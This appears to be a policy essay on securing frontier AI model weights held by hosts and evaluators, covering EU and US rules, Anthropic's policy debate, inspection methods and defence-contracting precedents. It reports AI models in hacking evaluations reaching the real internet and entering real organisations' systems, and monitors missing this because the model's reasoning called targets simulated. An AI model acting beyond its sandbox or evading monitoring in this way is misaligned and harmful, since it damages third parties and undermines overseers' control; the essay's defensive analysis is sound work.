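The register has to cover all locations, including a host's data centre. A developer can also encrypt its weights and check attestations remotely, but it can't search Amazon's data centres for intruders without Amazon's agreement. Samwald and colleagues don't specify who should do the searching. A developer could presumably rely on the host's word. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but they promised to protect only their own models. Microsoft's signature therefore doesn't obviously protect Claude's weights when they are in a Microsoft data centre.

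External evaluators qualify under the Code only if they have appropriate information security protocols in place and have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information they need. The confidentiality agreement is a contract. Someone could verify the security protocols, but the Code prescribes no method for doing so, and a developer could accept the evaluator's written policies as proof. The provision on staff vetting is firmer, because evaluators' access is subject to the clause on background checks for people who could read or alter unreleased weights. This lets a developer insist on vetting an evaluator's researchers before granting access.

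A developer that lets evaluators see activations or gradients must also consider the security risk and take appropriate precautions. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its model on them. It also means the developer has to negotiate for logs that might reveal a thief using an evaluator's login to collect the model's answers and train an imitation model on them.

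The Code calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and large developers such as OpenAI or Google would probably judge their own experts adequate. A developer that does commission a review passes the findings to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, along with a Model Report. The report describes the developer's Security Goal, its security measures, and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's scale of protection for weights. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report without redactions but, like an outside document reviewer, sees only what the developer chose to write about the parties that hold its weights.

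The Model Report is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. A model held only by evaluators and hosts may not have a report yet, although the duty to protect its weights has already begun. More models could be in this position for a time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

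A signatory to the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code expressly counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach, and unauthorised access to them is enough, even if nobody made a copy. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But the five days start only when the developer finds out, and an evaluator that hasn't signed the Code could wait a month to tell the developer without breaking its rules. The contract therefore has to set a deadline for the evaluator to report. Mistral's contract requires customers to report immediately.

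### California, New York, Washington and Britain

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

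SB 53 requires a developer to document its security but sets no minimum standard for that security. If a developer writes that it reads its hosts' security certificates, it complies by reading them. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. A careless evaluator might be one of the "external parties" the developer has to guard against, but SB 53 does not require the evaluator to protect the weights.

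SB 53 also has weaker reporting rules for leaks than the EU Code. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovered that weights had been stolen from an evaluator's server but no one had been hurt, it would have to tell EU authorities within five days but would not have to tell California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same general model. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that SB 53 and RAISE both wrote into law the idea of a safety framework, which developers had first adopted voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported. An auditor might ask how a signatory supervises the outside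 parties that hold its weights. But the accord is voluntary, and Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude, are not among the six.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to addressing holders directly. It divides duties by role, and *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists who has each duty. Developers must protect confidential weights. Both developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy an AI system in their own infrastructure, must keep an inventory of their assets and secure them. A bank that runs a model on its own machines is a system operator, and the weights are surely one of its assets. The code is voluntary, however, so the bank faces no penalty for ignoring it.

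### Anthropic's promise about its hosts

Developers also make public promises. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, required stronger protection for a model that could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic called the protection for weights the ASL-3 Security Standard and first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4, later that month (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

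The standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access.

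Anthropic promised that its own security programme would include plans for sample audits and attacks by independent experts. It also promised to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria", even when a partner hosts them in an environment with different safeguards.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking this policy. He had shown the company a version of his case a month or two earlier. He pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in so many of those companies' cloud regions, he reasoned, that its weights had to be in ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights, and the building's guards would work for the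 same company. The team could alter the access logs, or divert a new copy of the model to a machine it chose. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out of a machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, but he believed most data centres did not yet have them.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world. But it bothered him that a published commitment didn't seem to describe what the company was doing.

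Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections without exception wherever it deployed its models, including in the cloud. He couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant a host could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with Habryka's concern, and added comments off the record.

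Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought it natural to count people at a partner company as insiders if they had authorised access. His main worry about models at this level was that individuals or small groups of terrorists would get hold of them, and he didn't think theft by a major cloud provider added much to that danger. Habryka objected that this reading counted perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, whereas he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100.

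Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the footnote referred to access to systems. On his reading, if almost nobody at Amazon or Google has authorised access, the exclusion covers almost nobody there, so the attackers Anthropic promised to withstand include those companies' espionage teams after all. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't personally confident of it. They did not settle whether Anthropic was keeping its commitment.

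Another participant defended the hosts by citing Amazon's Nitro System, hardware designed so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims. Habryka answered that a mildly sophisticated team with free access to the hardware could still defeat it. NCC Group's review is the only outside examination of a host that anyone brought up, and it is weak evidence here. Amazon commissioned it, and it assessed the system's design, so it could not show what happens inside a particular data centre or at Google or Microsoft.

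Habryka had the better case on the wording. Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams without exempting those of its hosts, and its changelog justified excluding sophisticated insiders on the grounds that few "employees" were capable of theft. Karnofsky's argument about danger is reasonable, since a policy designed to keep weapons expertise from terrorists doesn't need to stop Microsoft. But a reader of the policy couldn't have known that this was the intended scope. Anthropic had also reserved the right to interpret unintentionally ambiguous text, with the chief executive or the official in charge of the policy deciding its meaning and aiming to clarify it in the next version.

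Outsiders could read the policy, see which regions the cloud companies offered Claude in, and study the NCC Group review. They couldn't see Anthropic's contracts with its hosts, the hosts' access logs, or the document on partners' environments that the policy required. Anthropic had promised to publish only summaries of its safeguards reports. It had also promised a yearly third-party review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore have confirmed that a document about Amazon's data centres existed without finding out whether it was accurate.

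### Developers' current policies

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, replaced this policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz reads it as keeping the ASL-3 protections for Anthropic's models and now requiring the company's security to cover insider threats. If so, Anthropic can no longer answer Habryka simply by calling a host's staff insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry reach the fourth of RAND's five security levels and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but this recommendation does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level by a given date.

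Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, has a section on what access the reviewers get. An external review could be much more useful than a check on procedure, because a reviewer can challenge the report's substance. How much anyone learns about hosts from it depends on how much the report covers them and whether the reviewer can check the evidence behind it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discusses the security of weights partly as a defence against Anthropic's own models, which is a different problem from defending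 against a host's staff.

Outsiders can follow roadmap goals more easily, but Anthropic decides when it has met them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal on finding ways round Anthropic's own safeguards as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. A similar goal for partners' data centres would give outsiders a date and a published result, but they would still be relying on Anthropic's own statement.

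Other developers' frameworks differ in the checks they include. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes regular validation of the company's security controls by third-party auditors. That is stronger than a promise to document, although the controls are OpenAI's own. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. Google runs its models mainly on machines it owns, so it depends less on other companies' data centres than Anthropic does, but it also sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on their own premises.

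Mistral's customer terms go further on paper than any of these frameworks because they let the company send an auditor to a customer's premises, though only with six weeks' notice. Anthropic and OpenAI may have privately negotiated similar rights with Amazon or Microsoft, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether any such rights have ever been used.

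## What can an inspection find that documents do not show?

Suppose a developer uses its audit right to send an inspector to a holder's office. The holder's security policy probably includes a rule such as "only five named researchers may open the folder containing the weights". The policy describes a control, which exists if someone has set the storage system to refuse everybody else. The control operates if the system has kept refusing them all year. It would have failed if, for example, an engineer loosened the setting one night to fix a fault and forgot to restore it.

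The holder can prove by email that it wrote an access rule. A screenshot of the settings page is evidence that the control existed on one machine at one moment. To find out whether it works, an inspector tries to log in with an account that isn't on the access list, then checks the past year's records of who opened the weights folder. The holder could email those records too, but the developer would have to trust it to send all of them. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu similarly says of government networks that a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together.

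Documents can also make a holder's security look worse than it is. An evaluator with ten staff may have careful habits but hardly any written policies, and an inspector would have to watch them work to find that out.

### Copies nobody counted

A holder's register might list two copies of the weights, one on a storage server and one on the machines that run the tests, but ordinary computing produces more. Backup software copies the server every night, perhaps to another building. The program that loads the model may leave a copy (a cache) on each machine's own disk so that it starts faster next time. A researcher may compress the model for a smaller machine and save it under a new name. The person who filled in the register didn't lie, but was thinking of the copies people had made on purpose.

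The inspector ignores the register at first and searches the storage for any group of very large files, whatever their names. A search for exact matches of the original would miss compressed copies, because compression changes every number in the file. The inspector also asks the backup administrator to restore a file deleted last month. If that works, weights deleted on the last day of the holder's contract will still be in its backups, and its deletion certificate will be false even if the signer believes it.

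Uncounted backups have exposed data at an AI research group before. In 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft researchers, who meant to share some training material, had published a link that opened 38 terabytes of storage. It held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link had been public since 2020. Nobody reported secret weights among the files, but the researchers' description of what they were sharing would not have mentioned the backups. Weights should be easier for an inspector to find than passwords or personal data, because hundreds of gigabytes are hard to overlook in a list sorted by size.

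### Routes the diagram leaves out

Holders usually have a network diagram, which typically shows the weights server behind a firewall with a single monitored connection to the outside. The diagram may have been accurate when someone drew it, but a hardware supplier may since have installed a remote maintenance line, or an engineer may have opened a temporary route for a software update and left it open.

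An inspector can check the network diagram against the network itself. The inspector tries to reach the outside world from the server by routes that should be blocked, and checks from outside which of the holder's machines respond. The inspector can also read the firewall's current rules and follow the cables round the room to look for devices that nobody recorded.

NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that attackers had entered the network of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, through a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that somebody had connected without permission. The attackers took about 500 megabytes from a mission system and went unnoticed for nearly a year. The auditors found that the laboratory's inventory of devices was incomplete. NASA's position resembles that of a developer whose files are stored on a contractor's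 network, but the case supports inspection only in part, because the audit came after the theft.

### Old accounts, shared passwords and shortcuts

When someone leaves, a manager signs a checklist confirming that the person's accounts are closed. An inspector can test this by comparing the personnel department's list of recent leavers with the accounts that still work. Contractors need a separate check because they often aren't on the personnel list. Accounts used by programs also need one, because programs never appear on a list of leavers. In 2021 criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote-access account. Its chief executive told a Senate committee that the company had not meant the account to be in use. Developers also have to control which accounts have access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a security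 drive begun in April cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

Shared passwords are harder to detect from documents, which list a personal login for every researcher. The inspector looks for accounts used in two places at once or while their owners are on holiday, and watches a few researchers start a test from the beginning. If one of them copies a password from a team chat, the password is shared. Sharing also makes a leak harder to investigate, because the access records identify only an account that several people use. The developer may trace the leak to the right company but be unable to identify the person responsible.

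Shortcuts are the hardest fault to detect from documents. The holder can produce a rule against copying weights to a personal workstation, and certificates showing that everyone has taken the training. But if the approved machine needs 40 minutes to load the model and a deadline is close, somebody will probably keep a copy where it loads faster. Evaluators can have very short deadlines. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulated attacks. An inspector finds shortcuts by sitting beside people as they do an ordinary task, noticing where the rules slow them down, and asking what they do then. People answer more freely when their manager is out of the room and the inspector has promised not to name them.

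### Logs nobody reads

A log is a computer's running record of events, such as who logged in and how much data left the building. Documents can easily show that a holder keeps its logs for a year, but an inspection can find out whether anyone reads them and acts on them. The inspector can ask who read last week's logs, what alarms they contained, and what anyone did about them. A better test is to set off an alarm on purpose, for instance by moving a dummy file as large as the weights, and see whether anyone calls about it.

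Logs are difficult to review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, because hacking is the task, so a dangerous action is hard to pick out among the legitimate ones that are also flagged. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts (the written record of what a model did), after the tests had finished, although it watched some high-risk tests as they ran. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the records of three incidents from 2026, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the worst one, because the reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated.

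Records can also be false. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared with METR. In August 2026, METR published the results of six days on site at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined there were spoofed. A reviewer who was only emailed a selection of transcripts probably could not have detected this reliably.

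### Subcontractors, and the Mythos Preview report

A contract annex may list the holder's subcontractors, but it tends to omit firms that nobody thinks of as handling the weights, such as the company that manages staff laptops and can install software on all of them. An inspector can find these firms by comparing the annex with invoices, visitor records and the email addresses attached to accounts, and by asking who repairs the machines at night.

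In April 2026 Anthropic had a security incident that came through a supplier. The company had just given Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* adds that Bloomberg's source claimed to have permission to use Anthropic's evaluation technology through a firm that did contract work for the company. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*,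 the company had detected no breach beyond that environment.

The group used the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not steal its weights. Anthropic could presumably shut them out once it knew which access they were using. The case is still relevant to weights because it shows how a vendor's staff can give access to people the developer does not know about.

Whether an inspection would have caught the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview depends on details that Anthropic hasn't published. A document review would probably have found nothing wrong if the contractor had a signed agreement and a valid login. An inspector who borrowed an ordinary contractor's account and tried to open things unrelated to that contractor's job might have found that the account had too much access, if it did. But the group got in on the first day. An inspection in March could have tested the account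 against older unreleased models, but it couldn't have found anyone using Mythos Preview. After that, the best chance of detection was a daily comparison of the people using the model with the people authorised to use it, which visiting inspectors don't do.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 organisations probably had access. He may be right. Counting the people who can reach a model is one of the most useful things an inspector does. The count needs to come from the systems, because a contract that allows access to every employee who needs it doesn't include a number.

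### The open connection at Irregular

The clearest recent example of a fault that documents did not show comes from Irregular, which tests how well AI models can hack. In its tests, the model attacks a fictional company to find a hidden piece of information, on a network that is supposed to be closed. The developer switches off the usual safeguards so that the test measures what the model can do without them.

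In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explains that its instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew. In a few runs Claude got into the systems of real organisations, and two of the three that Anthropic first identified had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. (It had not yet reached the other.)

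Other developers had used the same tests. Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular and exploited a weakness in another company's service (Engadget, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Meta has not confirmed a further claim that the model altered the company's internal environment, according to ComplexDiscovery. Google admitted in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It had not thought the incidents needed public disclosure because they did no harm (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Irregular says all four companies' incidents were one issue and that it told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

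None of this involved theft of weights either. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out, and the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Irregular very probably never had the weights, since in the testing arrangements that Anthropic now recommends, the evaluator's machines send requests to a model hosted elsewhere. But a developer wouldn't want its weights on a machine that can reach the internet when everyone responsible for it thinks it can't.

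A document review would have reinforced the mistake, because Anthropic's instructions to the model clearly stated that there was no internet access. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a test's contractual scope can be correct while its environment is wrong. A reviewer who compared both companies' descriptions of the setup might have spotted the misunderstanding, if both had written one. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing it with the customer, which suggests that the old process was less clear.

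An inspector at one of the test machines could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to reach any outside address. Anthropic says checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls such checks "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

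Testing the connection directly was far more efficient than reading transcripts for evidence of its use, because the open connection was there whether or not a model used it. In its first review, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered a real system. Someone reading runs at random would have had to read about 15,400 of them for an even chance of finding one of the six. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, with entry usually happening hundreds of steps in.

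A real inspection might not have gone so well. An inspector hired to protect weights might have skipped the test machines, which held none. Irregular also builds a separate environment for each scenario, so a developer can learn little from a clean result in December about an environment that Irregular builds in April. An inspector would probably also have missed that the fictional company in one test shared its name with a real website, which made things worse. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but the site was obscure and its first review missed this one. Even a perfect check goes out of date, because people register new websites every day.

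Anthropic has since asked its partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox (the sealed test environment) is closed. Irregular has reportedly cut off all internet access until it has a new process. US agencies took a similar position in October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and testing powerful AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that operators should confirm that logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart a system after an incident. The agencies also single out channels for copying weights as a concern and recommend independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

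Preparing for an outside investigation has already led a company to find something its own search missed. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts. Its staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate but had not yet read anything. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

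Access to the machines might settle some remaining questions. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents. The Record reports criticism that Irregular's account was less specific than the one Britain's AI Security Institute gave of its own tests, in which it named the models and gave the times of detection. SC Media's commentary argues that an evaluator should record the exact configuration of every test, so that a customer who learns of a fault three months later can ask whether it affected its own runs.

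### How many machines to check

An inspector who can't examine every machine has to choose some. Suppose a holder has 200 machines, 4 of them with a serious fault, and the inspector checks 30 at random. The visit finds nothing only if all four faulty machines are among the 170 that the inspector leaves alone. The chance of that is

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) ≈ 0.52

so the inspector finds at least one faulty machine 48% of the time. With 100 machines checked, the same calculation starts from 100/200 and gives a 94% chance. In general, with N machines, k of them faulty and n checked, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(N−k, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

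| Machines checked, out of 200 | 1 faulty | 4 faulty | 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 48% | 81% |
| 60 | 30% | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | over 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a bad habit that has spread through a company but poor at finding a single bad machine, which is all a thief needs. The figures also assume that the inspector recognises every fault in the machines sampled. If the inspector notices a fault only 80% of the time, the 48% falls to about 40%.

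An inspector can usually do better than choosing machines at random. If transfer records show that only 40 of the 200 machines have ever received files as large as the weights, and the four faulty machines are among them, then checking 30 of those 40, chosen at random, has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one faulty machine. For faults that a program can recognise, such as an old account or an open connection, the inspector can run the program on all 200 machines instead of sampling.

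The more serious weakness is that the number 200 comes from the holder. A machine that isn't on the list can't be selected, however large the sample, and the unauthorised Raspberry Pi at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was unlisted. An inspector should count the machines independently, from a network scan or purchase records, before drawing any sample.

### What a visit cannot catch

Holders can prepare for visits. Mistral's customers get about six weeks' warning, which is plenty of time to clear caches, close old accounts and tell staff what to say. Some of this preparation, such as closing old accounts, improves security, but the holder may relax again afterwards. Short notice helps, and so does checking things that are hard to tidy quickly, such as a year of access records or how long backups are kept.

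Faults also appear between visits. If an inspector visits once a year and finds every fault, a fault that begins at a random moment lasts six months on average. If each visit has only a 48% chance of finding it, as in the sample of 30 machines, the average rises to about 19 months, because the fault often survives at least one visit. As a rough comparison, open connections at Irregular went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and the company first noticed the problem in late July, though nobody has said that the same connection was open throughout. Annual visits usually miss brief faults. If an engineer opens a route for one week, a one-day visit has about a 2% chance of falling in that week.

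Copying a model's weights takes much less time than the gap between inspections on any schedule. A model with a trillion weights, rounded to one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer that in about 2.2 hours, so a thief could copy the model nearly 2,000 times during a six-month fault. Monthly visits would cut the average fault to about two weeks, which is still far longer than a thief needs. However, an inspector can check that a permanent control, such as a limit on outgoing data with an alarm that somebody answers at any hour, would detect the transfer.

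No visit can prove that a holder has kept no copy. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, and it may be at somebody's home. The inspector can look for traces, such as a record of someone attaching a drive, but a careful person may have removed them. A clean inspection should therefore reassure a developer much more about a careless holder than about a dishonest one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the holder has kept a copy. If an inspector would find a forgotten copy 60% of the time, a clean inspection lowers that chance to about 2%. If the inspector would find a deliberately hidden copy only 10% of the time, a clean inspection lowers it to about 4.5%.

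## Has inspection worked better than signed promises in other fields?

Nobody appears to have compared leaks from inspected and uninspected holders of model weights, and there are probably too few holders for a useful comparison. Other fields offer more evidence. The closest large case is American defence contracting, in which the government sends sensitive files to tens of thousands of companies and depends on their networks to protect the files.

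### Contractors who score themselves

Most of these files aren't classified, but contractors must still protect them. The US government calls them controlled unclassified information, and they include technical drawings and specifications. Since 2017, companies that hold such files for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version that applies to contractors has 110 requirements, covering things like who may log in, how staff monitor their systems and what they do after an attack.

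Contractors score themselves against the standard. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, with larger deductions for more dangerous gaps. The deductions total 313, so scores run from 110 down to −203. The company enters its score in a government database. This is a demanding form of self-attestation because the company has to go through the requirements one by one.

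Until self-scoring became compulsory in late 2020, the department relied mostly on the contract clause. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined the results. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from the defence trade association NDIA. The auditors picked 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, says ten contractors had weaknesses. A sample this small can't show how common the weaknesses were across the industry.

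*Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists ordinary faults, including weak passwords, unpatched software, poor control of portable drives and logins that needed only a password. All of these would matter to a developer whose weights were on such a network. The Defense Department had spent years writing security duties into its contracts, but Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used the required controls. The auditors suggested adding audit rights to contracts so that officials could assess the networks themselves.

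The DoD Inspector General's later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* examined universities and research groups, whose position is closer to that of an external evaluator. The auditors again found weak security and warned that such problems could go undetected because the new rule on assessments did not apply to existing contracts, including the ones they had reviewed. An AI developer that adds an audit right to its standard contract next year would have the same gap with everyone who already holds its weights, unless it renegotiates.

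### MorseCorp's two scores

The best-documented false score came from MorseCorp, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 the company gave itself 104 points out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its score was −142. MorseCorp admitted the main facts in a 2025 settlement (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*).

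A score of 104 means that MorseCorp claimed to have lost 6 of the 313 possible points, while the consultant's figure means that it had lost 252. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the company had not implemented 78% of the required measures. The two scores were eighteen months apart, so changes at the company or a stricter reading of the rules could explain some of the difference. But small differences of interpretation could not explain a gap of 246 points, and MorseCorp admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. The settlement does not indicate that anyone stole anything.

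MorseCorp left the score of 104 in the database until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's assessment showed it was wrong and three months after receiving a subpoena. The case began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. The outside assessment did not protect the government while only MorseCorp saw the result. A developer that pays for an assessment of an evaluator, or makes the evaluator pay for one, should have the assessor send the findings to both.

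Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) describes a similar case. A contractor called Logzone gave itself a nearly perfect score, a Defense Department audit found the score wildly inaccurate, and the company settled for about $500,000 in June 2026. In November, after another whistleblower's lawsuit, the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, which Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls the largest settlement of its kind so far. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that ILC had kept engineering documents with a cloud company for 20 months without making sure it met the required standard. For model weights, the equivalent of that cloud company would be a subcontractor the AI developer doesn't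 know about.

These three settlements show that severe legal penalties didn't stop some contractors from overstating their scores. They don't show how many contractors do so, because prosecutors pursue the worst cases they hear about. The government brought these cases under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards insiders who come forward. A developer suing an evaluator for a false certificate would normally have neither advantage.

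### The outside assessments that did not start

The Defense Department responded to false scores by introducing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it simplified in 2021. For most contractors, CMMC changes who confirms that they meet the requirements but hardly changes the requirements themselves. Level 1 covers basic contract information and needs only a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and all 110 requirements. For many Level 2 contracts, an accredited outside company would have to do the assessment. Level 3 adds protection against more capable attackers, and government staff would assess it.

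According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, CMMC Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments. Phase 2, with compulsory outside assessments at Level 2, was due to begin on 10 November 2026, and two further phases were to follow in 2027 and 2028.

The Department of War suspended CMMC Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it began, but kept the self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, officials may not require a Level 2 assessment by an outside company during the suspension, and must remove the requirement from contracts that already include it. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the suspension was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a congressional subcommittee.

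The largest planned move from self-attestation to outside assessment has produced no evidence on whether it reduces theft. Some contractors chose to get certified early, but companies that volunteer for an assessment are probably more careful to begin with.

The department's main reason for stopping was cost, and estimates vary widely. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the Pentagon's estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first Level 2 assessment. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the rest covers the company's preparation and staff time. The estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 per small firm. The head of a five-person company told the subcommittee that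 his quote was just under $200,000, including any fixes needed to pass.

Some of this money would pay for security that the contracts have required since 2017. A contractor that had honestly scored 110 would pay roughly the lower estimate, while one in MorseCorp's position would pay much more, mostly to fix its network. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's blog post that summarises reporting by others, contractors who answered the Pentagon's request for comments often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and some also named the assessment fees. If an evaluator tells a developer that an inspection is too expensive, the developer should ask how much of the price is the inspector's fee and how much is overdue work.

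There were also too few assessors. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification and that the programme had 92 authorised assessment companies in December 2025, or about 870 contractors per company. If every contractor needed an assessment every three years, each assessment company would have to complete around 290 a year, more than one every working day. An AI developer with five outside holders won't need assessments on this scale, but few people understand both network security and AI hardware.

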